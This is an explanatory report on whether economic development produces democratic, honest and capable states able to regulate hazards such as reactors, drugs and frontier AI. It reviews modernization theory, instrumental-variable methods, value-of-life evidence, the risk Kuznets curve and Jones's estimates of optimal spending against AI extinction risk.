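# Does national wealth produce institutions able to govern dangerous technologies?

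## What is being asked, and how causes are inferred from country data

Rich countries tend to have more democratic, honest and competent governments than poor ones. Social scientists have argued about the reason since at least the 1950s. One old answer, the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset's modernization hypothesis, is that economic development tends to create democracy and then to sustain it. If something like that is true, and if good government leads to good control of hazards, there is some reason to expect the rich states now building powerful AI to govern it competently, and to expect growth to help other states do the same.

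In this report, a dangerous technology is one whose failure or misuse can harm many people who did not choose the risk. Examples are nuclear reactors, new drugs, airliners and laboratory work on pathogens. The newest candidate is frontier AI, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time.

### From "rich" to "will govern AI well"

The inference holds only if three separate things are true. Higher income has to improve a country's general institutions. Good general institutions have to give the state real control over hazardous technologies. And whatever worked on reactors and drugs has to work on frontier AI too.

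Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Proof that growth makes countries democratic, for example, would not show whether democracies inspect reactors well. Doubts about the claims also compound. If each of the three had a four-in-five chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all three hold would be about one in two (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The assumption of independence is artificial, and wealth might also lead to safety by another route, since a rich state with mediocre institutions might hire good inspectors. But people who are optimistic because rich countries are well governed are relying on all three claims.

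The links also call for different kinds of evidence. Yearly data on income and general institutions cover well over a hundred countries and several decades, so statistics can help there. The evidence on the control of hazards is mostly histories of particular agencies and accidents. Only a few states have frontier AI developers to govern, and they have had only a few years to do it, so regression can't settle the question for AI. The statistical methods below therefore matter mainly for the link from income to institutions.

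### Three things people call "good institutions"

Democracy, quality of government and regulatory capacity are easy to run together, and much of the optimism about rich countries depends on doing so.

A democracy score is an index of political rights or electoral competition. The best-known one comes from Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates 195 countries every year. For *Freedom in the World 2026*, its analysts gave each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a total out of 100, with 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. They rate the freedoms that individuals actually enjoy and expressly do not rate the performance of governments.

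Quality of government is about performance: how honest, lawful and competent a state is, whether or not anyone can vote it out. Singapore is the standard case of the two coming apart. Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) puts the country at 48 out of 100, "Partly Free", with 1 point of 4 on whether the head of government came to power through free and fair elections. On safeguards against official corruption it gets 3 of 4. Transparency International, which compiles a yearly index of perceived corruption, places it third cleanest of 182 countries, according to CPIB's *2025 TI CPI* (2026), a notice from Singapore's own anti-corruption bureau. (The corruption item does sit inside the Freedom House total, so the two concepts overlap a little even in the measurement.)

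Regulatory capacity is narrower than either. It consists of the legal powers, expert staff, money and independence that a state needs to control one particular hazard, so a state can have plenty of capacity for one hazard and almost none for another. New Zealand is a rich democracy with a reputation for clean government, but it has never run a nuclear power station and has had no reason to build up a corps of power-reactor inspectors. If it bought a reactor, it would still lack those inspectors, however honest its courts are.

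### The raw pattern

*Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) plots democracy scores for 147 countries in the 1990s, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, against income per capita, which is a country's yearly output divided by its population. Like nearly all studies in this literature, it uses the logarithm of income. Equal percentage differences then take up equal space, so the step from $1,000 to $2,000 a head counts the same as the step from $20,000 to $40,000.

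The line through those points has a slope of 0.181, which means that, on average, a country twice as rich as another scored about 0.13 higher and a country ten times as rich scored about 0.42 higher. The latter is a big difference on a scale that stops at 1. But income accounts for only about 35 percent of the variation in the scores, so there can still be many rich autocracies and poor democracies.

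Quality of government follows income at least as closely as democracy does. *Income Growth and Institutional Quality* (Brückner and Gradstein, 2012) reports correlations between income and institutional quality, often above 0.70, for 1984 to 2007. (The 35 percent for democracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, but the countries and years differ, so the comparison is only rough.) The paper's measures come from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial rating service. One covers bribes, patronage and nepotism. Another covers the impartiality of the legal system and how far people obey the law. The broadest is an index of political risk that includes both, plus government stability, the safety of contracts, the role of the military, the competence of the bureaucracy and several other things.

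Within a country, changes in the three measures in these ratings are only weakly correlated (0.08 to 0.18), so "quality of government" is a looser bundle than the phrase suggests. None of the components measures the power to keep a dangerous product off the market. Bureaucratic competence comes closest, but not very close. The correlation of 0.70 between income and these ratings is therefore evidence about general institutions, but provides almost none about regulatory capacity.

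### Why the pattern does not settle the cause

Causation could run the other way, from institutions to wealth. Honest courts and secure property may make a country rich, in which case giving a badly governed country more money would not improve its government. Economists have put a good deal of work into showing that institutions have this effect.

An earlier cause could also have produced both prosperity and democracy, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is the more serious problem. For example, the way Europeans colonised a territory may have led it towards prosperity and elections or towards poverty and dictatorship. Wealth and democracy would then be correlated across countries even if neither affected the other. Adding more countries to the plot does not help, because history would have shaped both outcomes in those countries too.

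### Comparing a country with itself

Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of the United States and Colombia. The United States is richer and has the higher democracy score, so on a plot of countries the pair looks like evidence that income brings democracy. But the two countries differ in many other ways that go back centuries. Country fixed effects are a statistical control that removes every permanent difference between countries, measured or not, and leaves only the changes within each one. The researcher then asks whether Colombia becomes more democratic than usual when it becomes richer than usual, instead of whether the United States is more democratic than Colombia. This is also closer to Lipset's claim, which was about what happens to a country as it develops.

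The United States and Colombia illustrate the evidence that remains after this treatment. Both countries grew richer between 2005 and 2025. The American score on Freedom House's 100-point scale fell from 93 to 81, which counts against the modernization hypothesis. Colombia rose from "Partly Free" to "Free", which counts in favor of it; Freedom House's *Colombia* (2026) gives the country a score of 69. The United States is still ahead on both income and freedom, but that lead is not used as evidence. Part of the American decline also reflects a worldwide one (the average for European Union members fell 4 points), and researchers normally remove such common movements with a separate term for each period.

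Leaving aside extra controls, the equation that Acemoglu and colleagues estimate is:

score(i, t) = α · score(i, t−1) + γ · log income(i, t−1) + μ(t) + δ(i) + u(i, t)

The country is i and the period is t, which in most of their work is a five-year step. The term α measures how much a country's score persists from one period to the next. The term μ(t) is whatever affected all countries' scores at once, δ(i) is the fixed effect, a constant for each country, and u is everything else. The number of interest is γ, the effect of income.

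Older studies left out δ(i). When Acemoglu and colleagues also leave it out, using data on 150 countries from 1960 to 2000, they estimate γ at 0.072. This is smaller than the 0.181 above mainly because the equation includes the previous score, which already accounts for most of the lasting difference in scores between rich and poor countries. A 10 percent rise in income raises its natural logarithm by about 0.095, so it goes with a rise of about 0.007 (0.072 × 0.095) in a score that runs from 0 to 1.

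Because α is 0.706, some of that gain carries over into later periods, for a long-run total of 0.007 / (1 − 0.706), or about 0.024. When the paper came out, the gap between the United States and Colombia was 0.5. Taken at face value, the coefficient implies that Colombian income would have to rise nearly eightfold, and stay there, to close that gap in the long run. An estimate can therefore be highly statistically significant and still be small. This estimate also comes from the model without fixed effects. When Acemoglu and colleagues added them, the association disappeared, though other economists have contested that result.

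Fixed effects remove only the differences between countries that stay constant over time. A war or a new political movement can change income and democracy together, and the change in one will then look like an effect of the other. Fixed effects also remove much of the variation in income, so errors in the national accounts distort what remains more severely. If wealth changes politics over centuries, forty years of data will not show it.

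### Instrumental variables

The ideal experiment would be to give money to randomly chosen countries and observe their politics for a few decades. The substitute is an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the supposed cause but affects the outcome only through that cause. Angrist and Krueger (2001), in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification*, trace the idea to a 1928 study of the flaxseed market, which used changes in crop yield, caused mostly by weather, to estimate how buyers respond to price.

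An invented example shows the steps. Forty small countries live off cocoa. A windborne fungus ruins the crop in twenty of them. The wind determined which countries were hit, so the two groups were alike beforehand.

In the first stage, the researcher uses the fungus to predict income. Log income averages 9.0 in the countries the fungus spared and 8.8 in those it struck, so the second group is about 18 percent poorer. She then replaces each country's actual log income with the predicted figure, 9.0 or 8.8. This removes the differences in income that came from history, culture or good government and leaves only the difference due to the fungus.

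In the second stage, she relates democracy scores a few years later to predicted income. The spared countries average 0.60 and the stricken ones 0.59. The two groups differ by 0.20 in log income and 0.01 in the score, so the estimated effect is 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 for each unit of log income. This procedure is called two-stage least squares ("least squares" is the ordinary way of fitting a line to data). With a single yes-or-no instrument, it is equivalent to that one division.

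This method depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through income. Suppose the governments hit by the fungus also declare an emergency and postpone elections, which lowers their scores by 0.04 regardless of income. The gap between the groups is now 0.05, and the same division gives 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, five times the true effect. If a milder fungus had lowered log income by only 0.05, with the same emergency and postponed elections, the estimate would have been 0.85, seventeen times the true effect.

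Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science*, give the general formula. In a large sample the estimate settles at

true effect + Cov(z, u) / Cov(z, income)

where z is the instrument, u is everything else that moves the outcome, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things vary together. If the exclusion restriction holds and nature assigned the instrument more or less at random, the numerator is zero and the error vanishes. If not, a weak instrument makes the denominator small and the error large. More data will not cure it. With only one instrument the assumption is not directly testable either, so researchers have to argue for it.

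Researchers have often defended their choice of instrument badly. Many studies of income and conflict use rainfall as the instrument, reasoning that drought makes farmers poor and poverty leads to violence. In *Rainfall and conflict*, Sarsons (2015) checked this in Indian districts downstream of irrigation dams, where income depends much less on rain. Rainfall predicted riots there just as strongly as elsewhere, so something other than income must have connected the two. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon argues that each study using weather as an instrument for a new cause is evidence of another route by which weather affects politics, which is a problem for all the other studies that use it. Mellon counts 194 potential violations of the assumption that weather affects the outcome only through the cause being studied.

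Other instruments have the same problem as rainfall. Lal and colleagues replicated 67 articles from three leading political science journals, containing 70 research designs. The instrumented estimate was larger than the ordinary one in 68 of the 70 designs, and at least five times as large in 24. This is odd, because researchers usually use an instrument when they worry that the ordinary estimate is too large. Among the non-experimental studies, the inflation was worst where the instrument was weakest, as the formula predicts when the exclusion restriction fails. Lal and colleagues allow that measurement error and differences between countries may explain part of it. Even so, a surprisingly large instrumented estimate of income's effect on institutions is a reason to suspect the instrument before looking for a theory to explain the effect.

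Research on income and institutions has the same weak point. Acemoglu and colleagues use a country's past savings rate as one of their instruments, and they concede that people may save differently when they expect a change of regime. Brückner and Gradstein, who use oil prices, note that the restriction would fail if oil money changed inequality and inequality in turn changed institutions.

Even with a sound instrument, the estimate applies only to those whose behaviour the instrument changed, as Angrist and Krueger stress. An instrument built on oil prices therefore measures the effect of oil income in countries that have oil or have to buy it. The estimate alone cannot show whether a country that grew rich by building factories or writing software would respond in the same way.

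## The view that wealth produces capable government

The usual starting point is Lipset's *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). Lipset did not think the idea was new. He traced it back to Aristotle and restated it as a matter of odds: the richer a nation is, "the greater the chances that it will sustain democracy". (Sustaining a democracy is different from creating one, and the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues later argued that wealth does only the former.)

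### What Lipset compared

Lipset defined democracy as a system with regular constitutional opportunities to change who governs. He classified countries as "more" or "less" democratic, and compared them only within broad regions because political practices differed widely around the world. A European or English-speaking country counted as more democratic only if its democracy had been continuous since the First World War and no fascist or communist movement had won a fifth of the vote in the previous 25 years. A Latin American country needed only to have had more or less free elections for most of the period since that war.

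He then compared the groups on wealth, industry, education and urban life. Some of Lipset's figures:

| | Europe and English-speaking, more democratic | Europe and English-speaking, less democratic | Latin America, more democratic | Latin America, less democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income per capita | $695 | $308 | $171 | $119 |
| People per motor vehicle | 17 | 143 | 99 | 274 |
| Employed men working in agriculture | 21% | 41% | 52% | 67% |
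| Literacy | at least 96% | 85% | 74% | 46% |

The more democratic countries were also more urban on all three of Lipset's measures. But the less democratic European countries were, on average, nearly twice as rich as the more democratic Latin American ones. His looser standard for Latin America may partly explain this, but his averages don't show a single income level above which countries become democratic.

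In a footnote, Lipset called his conclusion a "statistical" statement that was bound to have many exceptions. He compared it to the tendency of poorer people in England to vote Labour, though a large minority of them did not. Germany had the industry, cities and schools of a democracy and still fell to the Nazis. Lipset argued that powerful Germans had never accepted the Weimar Republic as legitimate, so it could not survive the Depression, while countries whose citizens did accept their system stayed democratic through the same crisis. Prosperity can lead people to accept a government as legitimate, but this takes generations.

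He also thought that causation ran both ways. A democracy that arrived "prematurely" in a poor country might survive and then build the schools and private associations that democracies need. He ended the article by warning that his findings do not justify "the optimistic liberal's hope" that more wealth will necessarily spread democracy. The record of his own forecasts supports the warning. The five countries in Asia and the Middle East that he thought had the best prospects were Israel, Japan, Lebanon, the Philippines and Turkey. Turkey had a military coup in 1960, the Philippines came under martial law in 1972, and civil war broke out in Lebanon in 1975.

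### How wealth might change politics

Averages like Lipset's can't show causation, so much of the case rests on the mechanisms. His best evidence was on education, because it came from surveys of individuals in several countries. Education predicted tolerance for opposition, ethnic minorities and multi-party systems better than income or occupation did. Treisman's review of the debate, *Economic Development and Democracy* (2019), adds some more practical effects. Educated people know how to organise and negotiate, they create a market for newspapers, and universities supply students, who take part in many revolutions. What schools teach also matters. Treisman cites a study in which a new Chinese curriculum made students more sceptical of "unconstrained democracy".

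Growth also changes a country's class structure. Lipset pictured a poor country as a tall pyramid with a huge base of poor people, and a richer one as a diamond with a large middle class. That middle class can reward moderate parties and punish extreme ones, and workers with some security and schooling can wait for gradual reform. Treisman adds that a ruler can seize land or a factory fairly easily, but has more trouble seizing skills, ideas or money held abroad. As an economy comes to depend on those, rulers who want tax revenue may have to give taxpayers some say in government spending.

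Lipset's argument about the stakes of losing power is weaker. He thought it matters less who wins in a rich country, because there is enough wealth that some redistribution makes little difference. Treisman objects that if a poor majority can take some of the elite's property, it has no clear reason to stop there. And in most historical transitions, no wealthy elite agreed to share power; often a revolution or a group of generals threw the incumbents out. This is a good objection to the claim about redistribution, but less so to Lipset's related point about office. An official in a poor country may have no comparable way to make a living outside government, and so has more reason to hold on to the job.

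In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel draw on surveys of 81 societies between 1981 and 2001 to argue that wealth affects government mainly by changing what people value. In their account, industrialization makes people more secular and mobilizes the masses, which made fascism and communism possible as well as modern democracy. With the later move into services and knowledge work, people who grow up taking survival for granted put more weight on "self-expression values", such as free choice, tolerance, trust and taking part in politics, and they demand a government that responds to them. The process can reverse when people come to feel that their survival is under threat.

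Welzel and Inglehart (2008), in *The Role of Ordinary People in Democratization*, apply this to honest government as well as to elections. They measure "effective democracy" by multiplying a Freedom House score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, by a World Bank score for control of corruption that runs from 0 to 1. A country with 90 for freedom but only 0.4 for control of corruption would get 36. The UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and literacy, accounts for 60 percent of the differences between countries on this measure, but only 41 percent of the differences in the Freedom House score alone. Self-expression values account for 81 percent of the differences in effective democracy. Stated support for democracy accounts for only 20 percent, and was more common in Albania and Azerbaijan than in Sweden or Switzerland.

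These comparisons are between countries, so an older cause could still explain the wealth, the values and the institutions. Welzel and Inglehart's best reply is that by 1990, after four decades of communist rule, the people of East Germany and Czechoslovakia had strong self-expression values. No democratic institutions were in place to produce those values, and both countries were among the most economically advanced in the communist world. But Czechoslovakia had been a democracy between the world wars, so the example doesn't entirely rule out an older cause.

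### Paying for a capable state

A public that wants good government still needs officials who can provide it. Lipset thought that poor countries rely more on nepotism, which hinders efficient bureaucracy, but he said little more about it. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson have a fuller theory of what they call state capacity. Besley, Persson and Dann (2021), in *Pillars of Prosperity*, divide this capacity into three parts. Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise taxes from a broad base. Legal capacity is the ability to enforce contracts, protect property and regulate markets. Collective capacity is the ability to turn money into public goods and services, and they measure it by education and life expectancy.

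Taxation is the clearest example of how wealth could make government more capable. Besley and Persson (2014), in *Why Do Developing Countries Tax So Little?*, report that poor countries typically collect 10 to 20 percent of national output in taxes, while rich ones average about 40 percent. Top income-tax rates are roughly the same in both, so the difference is in how much income the authorities can tax. Collecting taxes gets easier as an economy shifts from street vendors, who keep no formal records, to large companies, which have bank accounts, investors who want to see the books, and payrolls from which they can withhold their workers' tax.

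This makes the gap between government budgets wider than the gap between incomes. A state that collects 15 percent of an average income of $2,000 has $300 to spend per person, while one that collects 40 percent of $50,000 has $20,000. The second country is 25 times as rich, but its government has 67 times as much money per person. It has to pay its officials more, though, which uses up part of the advantage.

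Governments still have to decide to build the tax system. Besley and Persson treat fiscal capacity as an investment that brings benefits later, and unaccountable governments may have little reason to make it. They cite research showing that India's income-tax revenue had stagnated at around 0.5 percent of output since 1986 because exemptions kept growing. China's tax revenue declined between 1978 and 1994, even though the economy grew rapidly, and recovered only after a major reform.

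Besley and Persson therefore agree with Lipset only in part. When they compare tax shares across 86 countries and include measures of corruption, property rights and limits on executive power, income is no longer a significant predictor, though they warn against reading this as a causal result. Their broader theory is that wealth, peace and state capacity have common causes and reinforce one another, but slowly. *State capacity and development clusters*, their VoxEU article with Chris Dann, uses an algorithm to group 67 countries by income, state capacity and political violence in 1990, 2000 and 2016. Hardly any country changed groups. If growth reliably produced capable states within a generation, more of them should have moved.

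### Predispositions and triggers

Treisman proposes a "conditional modernization theory" to explain why a country's economy can grow for decades without political change. In this theory, development only predisposes a country to democracy, and some event has to trigger the change. Only dictatorship is stable at low incomes, and only democracy is stable at high incomes. At middle incomes, either can last, depending on what people expect of each other. Few citizens will join a revolt, and few insiders will desert the ruler, unless they think many others will do the same. A shock can change those expectations quickly. In a poor dictatorship, the same shock usually just replaces one dictator with another.

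According to Treisman, the most important trigger is the leader's departure. An economic crisis or a military defeat activates the effect of income only if it brings down the ruler, and a peaceful handover or a natural death can also activate it. If a dictator has a 7 percent chance of leaving office in any given year, a departure is unlikely this year, however developed the country is, but the chance of at least one departure over twenty years is 77 percent (1 − 0.93²⁰). A researcher who looked only at year-to-year changes could therefore miss even a large effect of income.

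Fast growth helps a dictator survive by keeping the public content and the treasury full, but the higher income it produces makes the regime more vulnerable when something goes wrong. Indonesia's income per capita tripled under Suharto, who looked secure in 1996. Protests forced him out in 1998, after a sharp economic crisis.

Treisman uses this theory to answer the standard counterexamples. Germany and Japan industrialized without becoming stable democracies, military juntas took over the richest countries of Latin America in the 1970s, and the Soviet bloc stayed communist while its scientists explored space. He replies that "none lasted". By the time he wrote, Germany and Japan had long been stable democracies, elected governments had replaced the South American juntas, and almost all the countries of the former Soviet bloc were more democratic than they had been thirty years earlier. Argentina,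 for example, was authoritarian until 1912, when its income reached almost $7,000 a head. It then switched back and forth until 1983, when income was approaching $13,000, and has been a democracy since. The remaining exceptions are Singapore and the big oil exporters, and Treisman argues that the oil exporters got rich without modernizing.

The reply is strong, but it has weaknesses. Foreign armies occupied Germany and Japan and had a lot of influence over what came next. A defender of the theory can also say of any rich dictatorship that it has not democratized yet. But it would count against the theory if rich autocracies without oil kept changing leaders and stayed autocratic. Singapore, which changed prime ministers peacefully in 1990, 2004 and 2024, looks rather like such a case. Treisman himself calls it the one anomaly that is harder to explain.

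The exceptions can also last a long time. The Soviet Union survived nearly seventy years, long enough to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a fleet of power reactors.

### What this implies for hazardous technologies

All of these scholars were writing about government in general, so any prediction about reactors or pathogens extends their arguments. The most direct prediction is that richer states should have more expert regulators, because they have more tax revenue and are more likely to hire on merit. This doesn't depend on democracy, so it should hold for Singapore as well as for Sweden. But India's income tax shows that governments don't always build the institutions they can afford. They may also build selectively. Besley, Dann and Persson note in the VoxEU article that China works hard to provide health care and education but avoids legal institutions that would constrain the Communist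 Party. A state like that might regulate private companies strictly while barely regulating its own laboratories.

Richer countries should also have a public that can demand protection. Educated people with free media can more easily find out about a danger, and Inglehart and Welzel find that petitions, demonstrations and boycotts become more common as self-expression values spread. The same values might sometimes reduce safety. Inglehart and Welzel describe a shift in emphasis "from state authority to individual autonomy", and people who prize their autonomy may object to a quarantine or to limits on a risky product they like using.

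Treisman's theory suggests, by analogy, that reform should follow shocks. A rich state would already have the money, experts and organised public needed for reform, so a disaster would be enough to prompt it. A poor state might suffer the same disaster and change little. The analogy is loose because the shocks in Treisman's theory work by removing a ruler, which industrial accidents rarely do. The analogy also implies that even a rich state may regulate a new technology badly until something goes wrong, which is tolerable only if the first disaster is small enough to recover from.

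## The view that richer societies choose more safety

Lipset and Treisman expected wealth to change government first. Some economists argue that wealth can lead to stricter control of hazards even if the form of government stays the same. Richer people want more safety and will give up more of their income to get it, and a government that responds to them will provide it.

### Why the rich would pay more

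The more money a person has, the less an extra dollar matters to her. But she would still lose everything if she died, and she has more to lose as her life gets better. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built much of his work on this contrast. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) recounts his 2016 finding that a society that becomes rich enough may do best to slow or even stop the development of risky technologies.

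Suppose, for example, that a person's utility, or wellbeing, is u(c) = 5 − 1/c, where c is her consumption, and that death has a utility of 0. Doubling her consumption from 1 to 2 raises her utility from 4 to 4.5. Doubling it again adds only 0.25, and no amount of consumption can raise her utility above 5.

She now faces a 1 percent risk of death, so her expected utility is 0.99 × u(c). She would pay to remove the risk until her lower consumption, c′, left her no better off than that:

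5 − 1/c′ = 0.99 × (5 − 1/c)

At c = 1 the right-hand side is 3.96, so 1/c′ is 1.04 and c′ is about 0.962. She would give up 3.8 percent of her consumption.

| Consumption | Utility | Most she would pay | Share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.038 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.165 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 4.75 | 0.639 | 16% |

A person four times as rich would pay about 17 times as much to remove the same risk.

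This depends on the shape of the utility function. If her utility were the square root of her consumption, she would pay 2 percent at every level of consumption. Economists describe the shape with a number, γ, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of one more dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. In the table γ is 2, and with the square root it is 0.5. The share that people will pay keeps rising as they get richer if γ is above 1, and levels off if it is below 1.

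### The risk Kuznets curve

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply this reasoning to existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes the total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They set out the steps in an earlier version (2024).

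The first is the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year. What matters for long-term survival is the hazard added up over all future years:

probability of survival = e^(−total hazard)

If the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year forever, its total over all years grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, the total is only about 0.14, which gives an 87 percent chance of never having a catastrophe.

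If existing technology is already dangerous, stopping technological development is dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably go wrong. Developing faster along the same path means spending less time at each dangerous stage.

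That argument helps only if later stages are safer, and wealth is supposed to provide the reason. The model has a planner who chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people actually get to consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by going without products that the planner bans. If A is the level of technology,

consumption = A × x

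hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄, α and β are constants. In the paper's simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology therefore doubles the hazard if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. If technology doubles and the planner holds consumption where it was, the hazard falls by half. This works because β is larger than α. If it were not, nothing short of consumption falling to zero would prevent an eventual catastrophe.

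The planner weighs the benefit of a little more consumption against the harm, which is the resulting increase in the hazard multiplied by the value of civilization's future. While people are poor, the benefit is larger, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to cut x and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is called the risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for income inequality.

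If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks by a steady percentage each year, which is fast enough to give civilization some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or never approaches zero, and civilization cannot survive indefinitely even with the best policy.

The simulation uses a γ of 1.5 and has technology growing at 2 percent a year. If it starts in 1949, the hazard reaches about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around 2049. Under the model's formulas, long-run consumption grows at only 0.8 percent a year, because so much of the gain from technology goes into safety. The chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the illustration clear, so these figures aren't forecasts. Oddly,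 the planner gives up nothing for safety until the hazard peaks, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a small change to the hazard formula would remove this result.

This argument assumes that the danger comes from having a technology, but it may come from developing it, as when each new experiment could go disastrously wrong. If an experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, speeding up the experiments leaves the total risk unchanged, at least without a policy response. If running several at once is more dangerous than running them in turn, speeding up raises the total risk. The safest growth rate can then be limited, but it stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all", according to a passage of the 2025 version reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog. State risk is the danger from technology that already exists. For AI, the effect of faster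 growth on safety therefore depends heavily on whether the danger comes mainly from running the current models or from building the next ones.

### Do richer people buy more safety?

Economists measure the demand for safety as the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, this value is the $10 million they would together pay to prevent one expected death. If this value grows faster than income, people will spend a growing share of their income to remove the same risk.

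The value of life seems to grow only slightly faster than income. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. It finds that a country with 1 percent more income per capita has a value of life about 1.1 percent higher, with an uncertainty range of 0.67 to 1.55 percent. On that central estimate, doubling income would slightly more than double the value of life, whereas doubling consumption in the invented example above multiplies it by more than four.

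In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of the risk Kuznets curve, the same figure approaches γ in the long run if γ is above 1, and 1 if γ is below 1. The OECD's range therefore includes values that would make long-term survival possible and values that would rule it out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their value of γ, 1.5, from macroeconomic studies. It is near the top of the OECD's range.

The evidence is even weaker for the rich countries that are building AI. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates the income elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 in other countries. However, Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, find support for elasticities above 1 in research on long-term growth, which is closer to what the theory describes. The OECD also estimated the elasticity from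 changes within countries over time, but the result was far too imprecise to settle the matter.

### What governments have done about pollution and roads

People may want safety without getting it, so we should also look at policy and actual harm. In *Environmental Regulation and Development*, Dasgupta, Mody and colleagues (2001) scored the environmental policies of 31 countries from reports their governments wrote for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Richer countries had markedly stricter and more developed regulation. So did countries with secure property rights and efficient public administration, but these tend to be the richer countries. The scores also depend on what governments reported about themselves.

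Grossman and Krueger (1995), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, analysed pollution measurements from monitoring stations in cities and rivers around the world. Most pollutants first rose with income and then fell. Sulphur dioxide peaked at an income of about $4,100 per person in 1985 dollars, and most of the others peaked below $8,000. Grossman and Krueger thought the improvement came mainly from richer citizens demanding stricter rules, and was not automatic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model relies on the same mechanism.

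Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002), in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, retested the curve with corrected air pollution data, more cities and ten more years of measurements. The location of the peak, and sometimes the shape of the whole curve, depended on which observations and statistical controls they used. They found little support for a general pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Many rich countries did clean up their air, but this doesn't show that a country reaching a particular income will do the same.

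Road deaths are a better test in some ways, since they are easier to count and a government can do a lot to prevent them. In *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, Kopits and Cropper (2005) used data on 88 countries from 1963 to 1999, with country fixed effects. They split deaths per person into vehicles per person and deaths per vehicle. As a poor country grows, vehicles per person rise faster than deaths per vehicle fall, so deaths per person rise. Above an income of about $8,600 per person, in 1985 international dollars, deaths per vehicle fall faster than vehicles per person rise, so deaths per person fall.

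The theory predicts this kind of curve, and it appears within countries over time. Still, some of the fall may come from better hospitals or from people driving instead of walking, neither of which requires strict regulation. Income also leaves a lot unexplained among rich countries. The United States is richer than Britain, but an American is more than four times as likely to die on the road.

Rich countries may also have dealt with smoke and car crashes because both hurt people regularly, close to home, and in ways that voters can see. But most of the harm from a country's carbon dioxide falls on other countries and later generations. *Stoking the Fires?* (Holtz-Eakin and Selden, 1995) estimated that carbon dioxide emissions per head would not peak until income per head reached about $35,000 in 1986 dollars, far beyond what any major country had reached by then.

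### How much to spend against AI risk

Jones uses the value of life to ask how much a country should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

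His model has a single danger that may strike at the end of a ten-year period. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent with no spending on safety. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even though the model counts only the lives of people already alive, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

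Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and most of the other inputs over wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), a Stanford article in which Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

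These percentages look too high given Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, but he values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 years' GDP. The model seems to include the cost of only one of the ten years. If it included all ten, the first dollar spent in the baseline would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

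Spending on safety becomes worthwhile again if the risk is larger. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a 5 percent risk and the rest of the baseline unchanged, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Giving some weight to future generations would raise that amount further. So the economic case for very large spending is sound if these researchers are roughly right, but a low estimate of the risk weakens it much more than the simulations suggest.

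### If there is no such planner

The planner in these models acts on people's wishes, knows how dangerous each technology is, and cares about all of the harm, but real governments fall short in all three respects.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their more optimistic results assume optimal policy, and they give an example of what can happen without it. In the example, the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule that divides the hazard by the square of time. The total hazard over time is finite, so survival is possible. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows with time to the power of 1.5, but safety measures stay on the same schedule, the total becomes infinite and a catastrophe is certain. A legislature that takes years to pass a law, whatever the industry is doing, looks more like this example than like a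 planner who chooses optimal policy.

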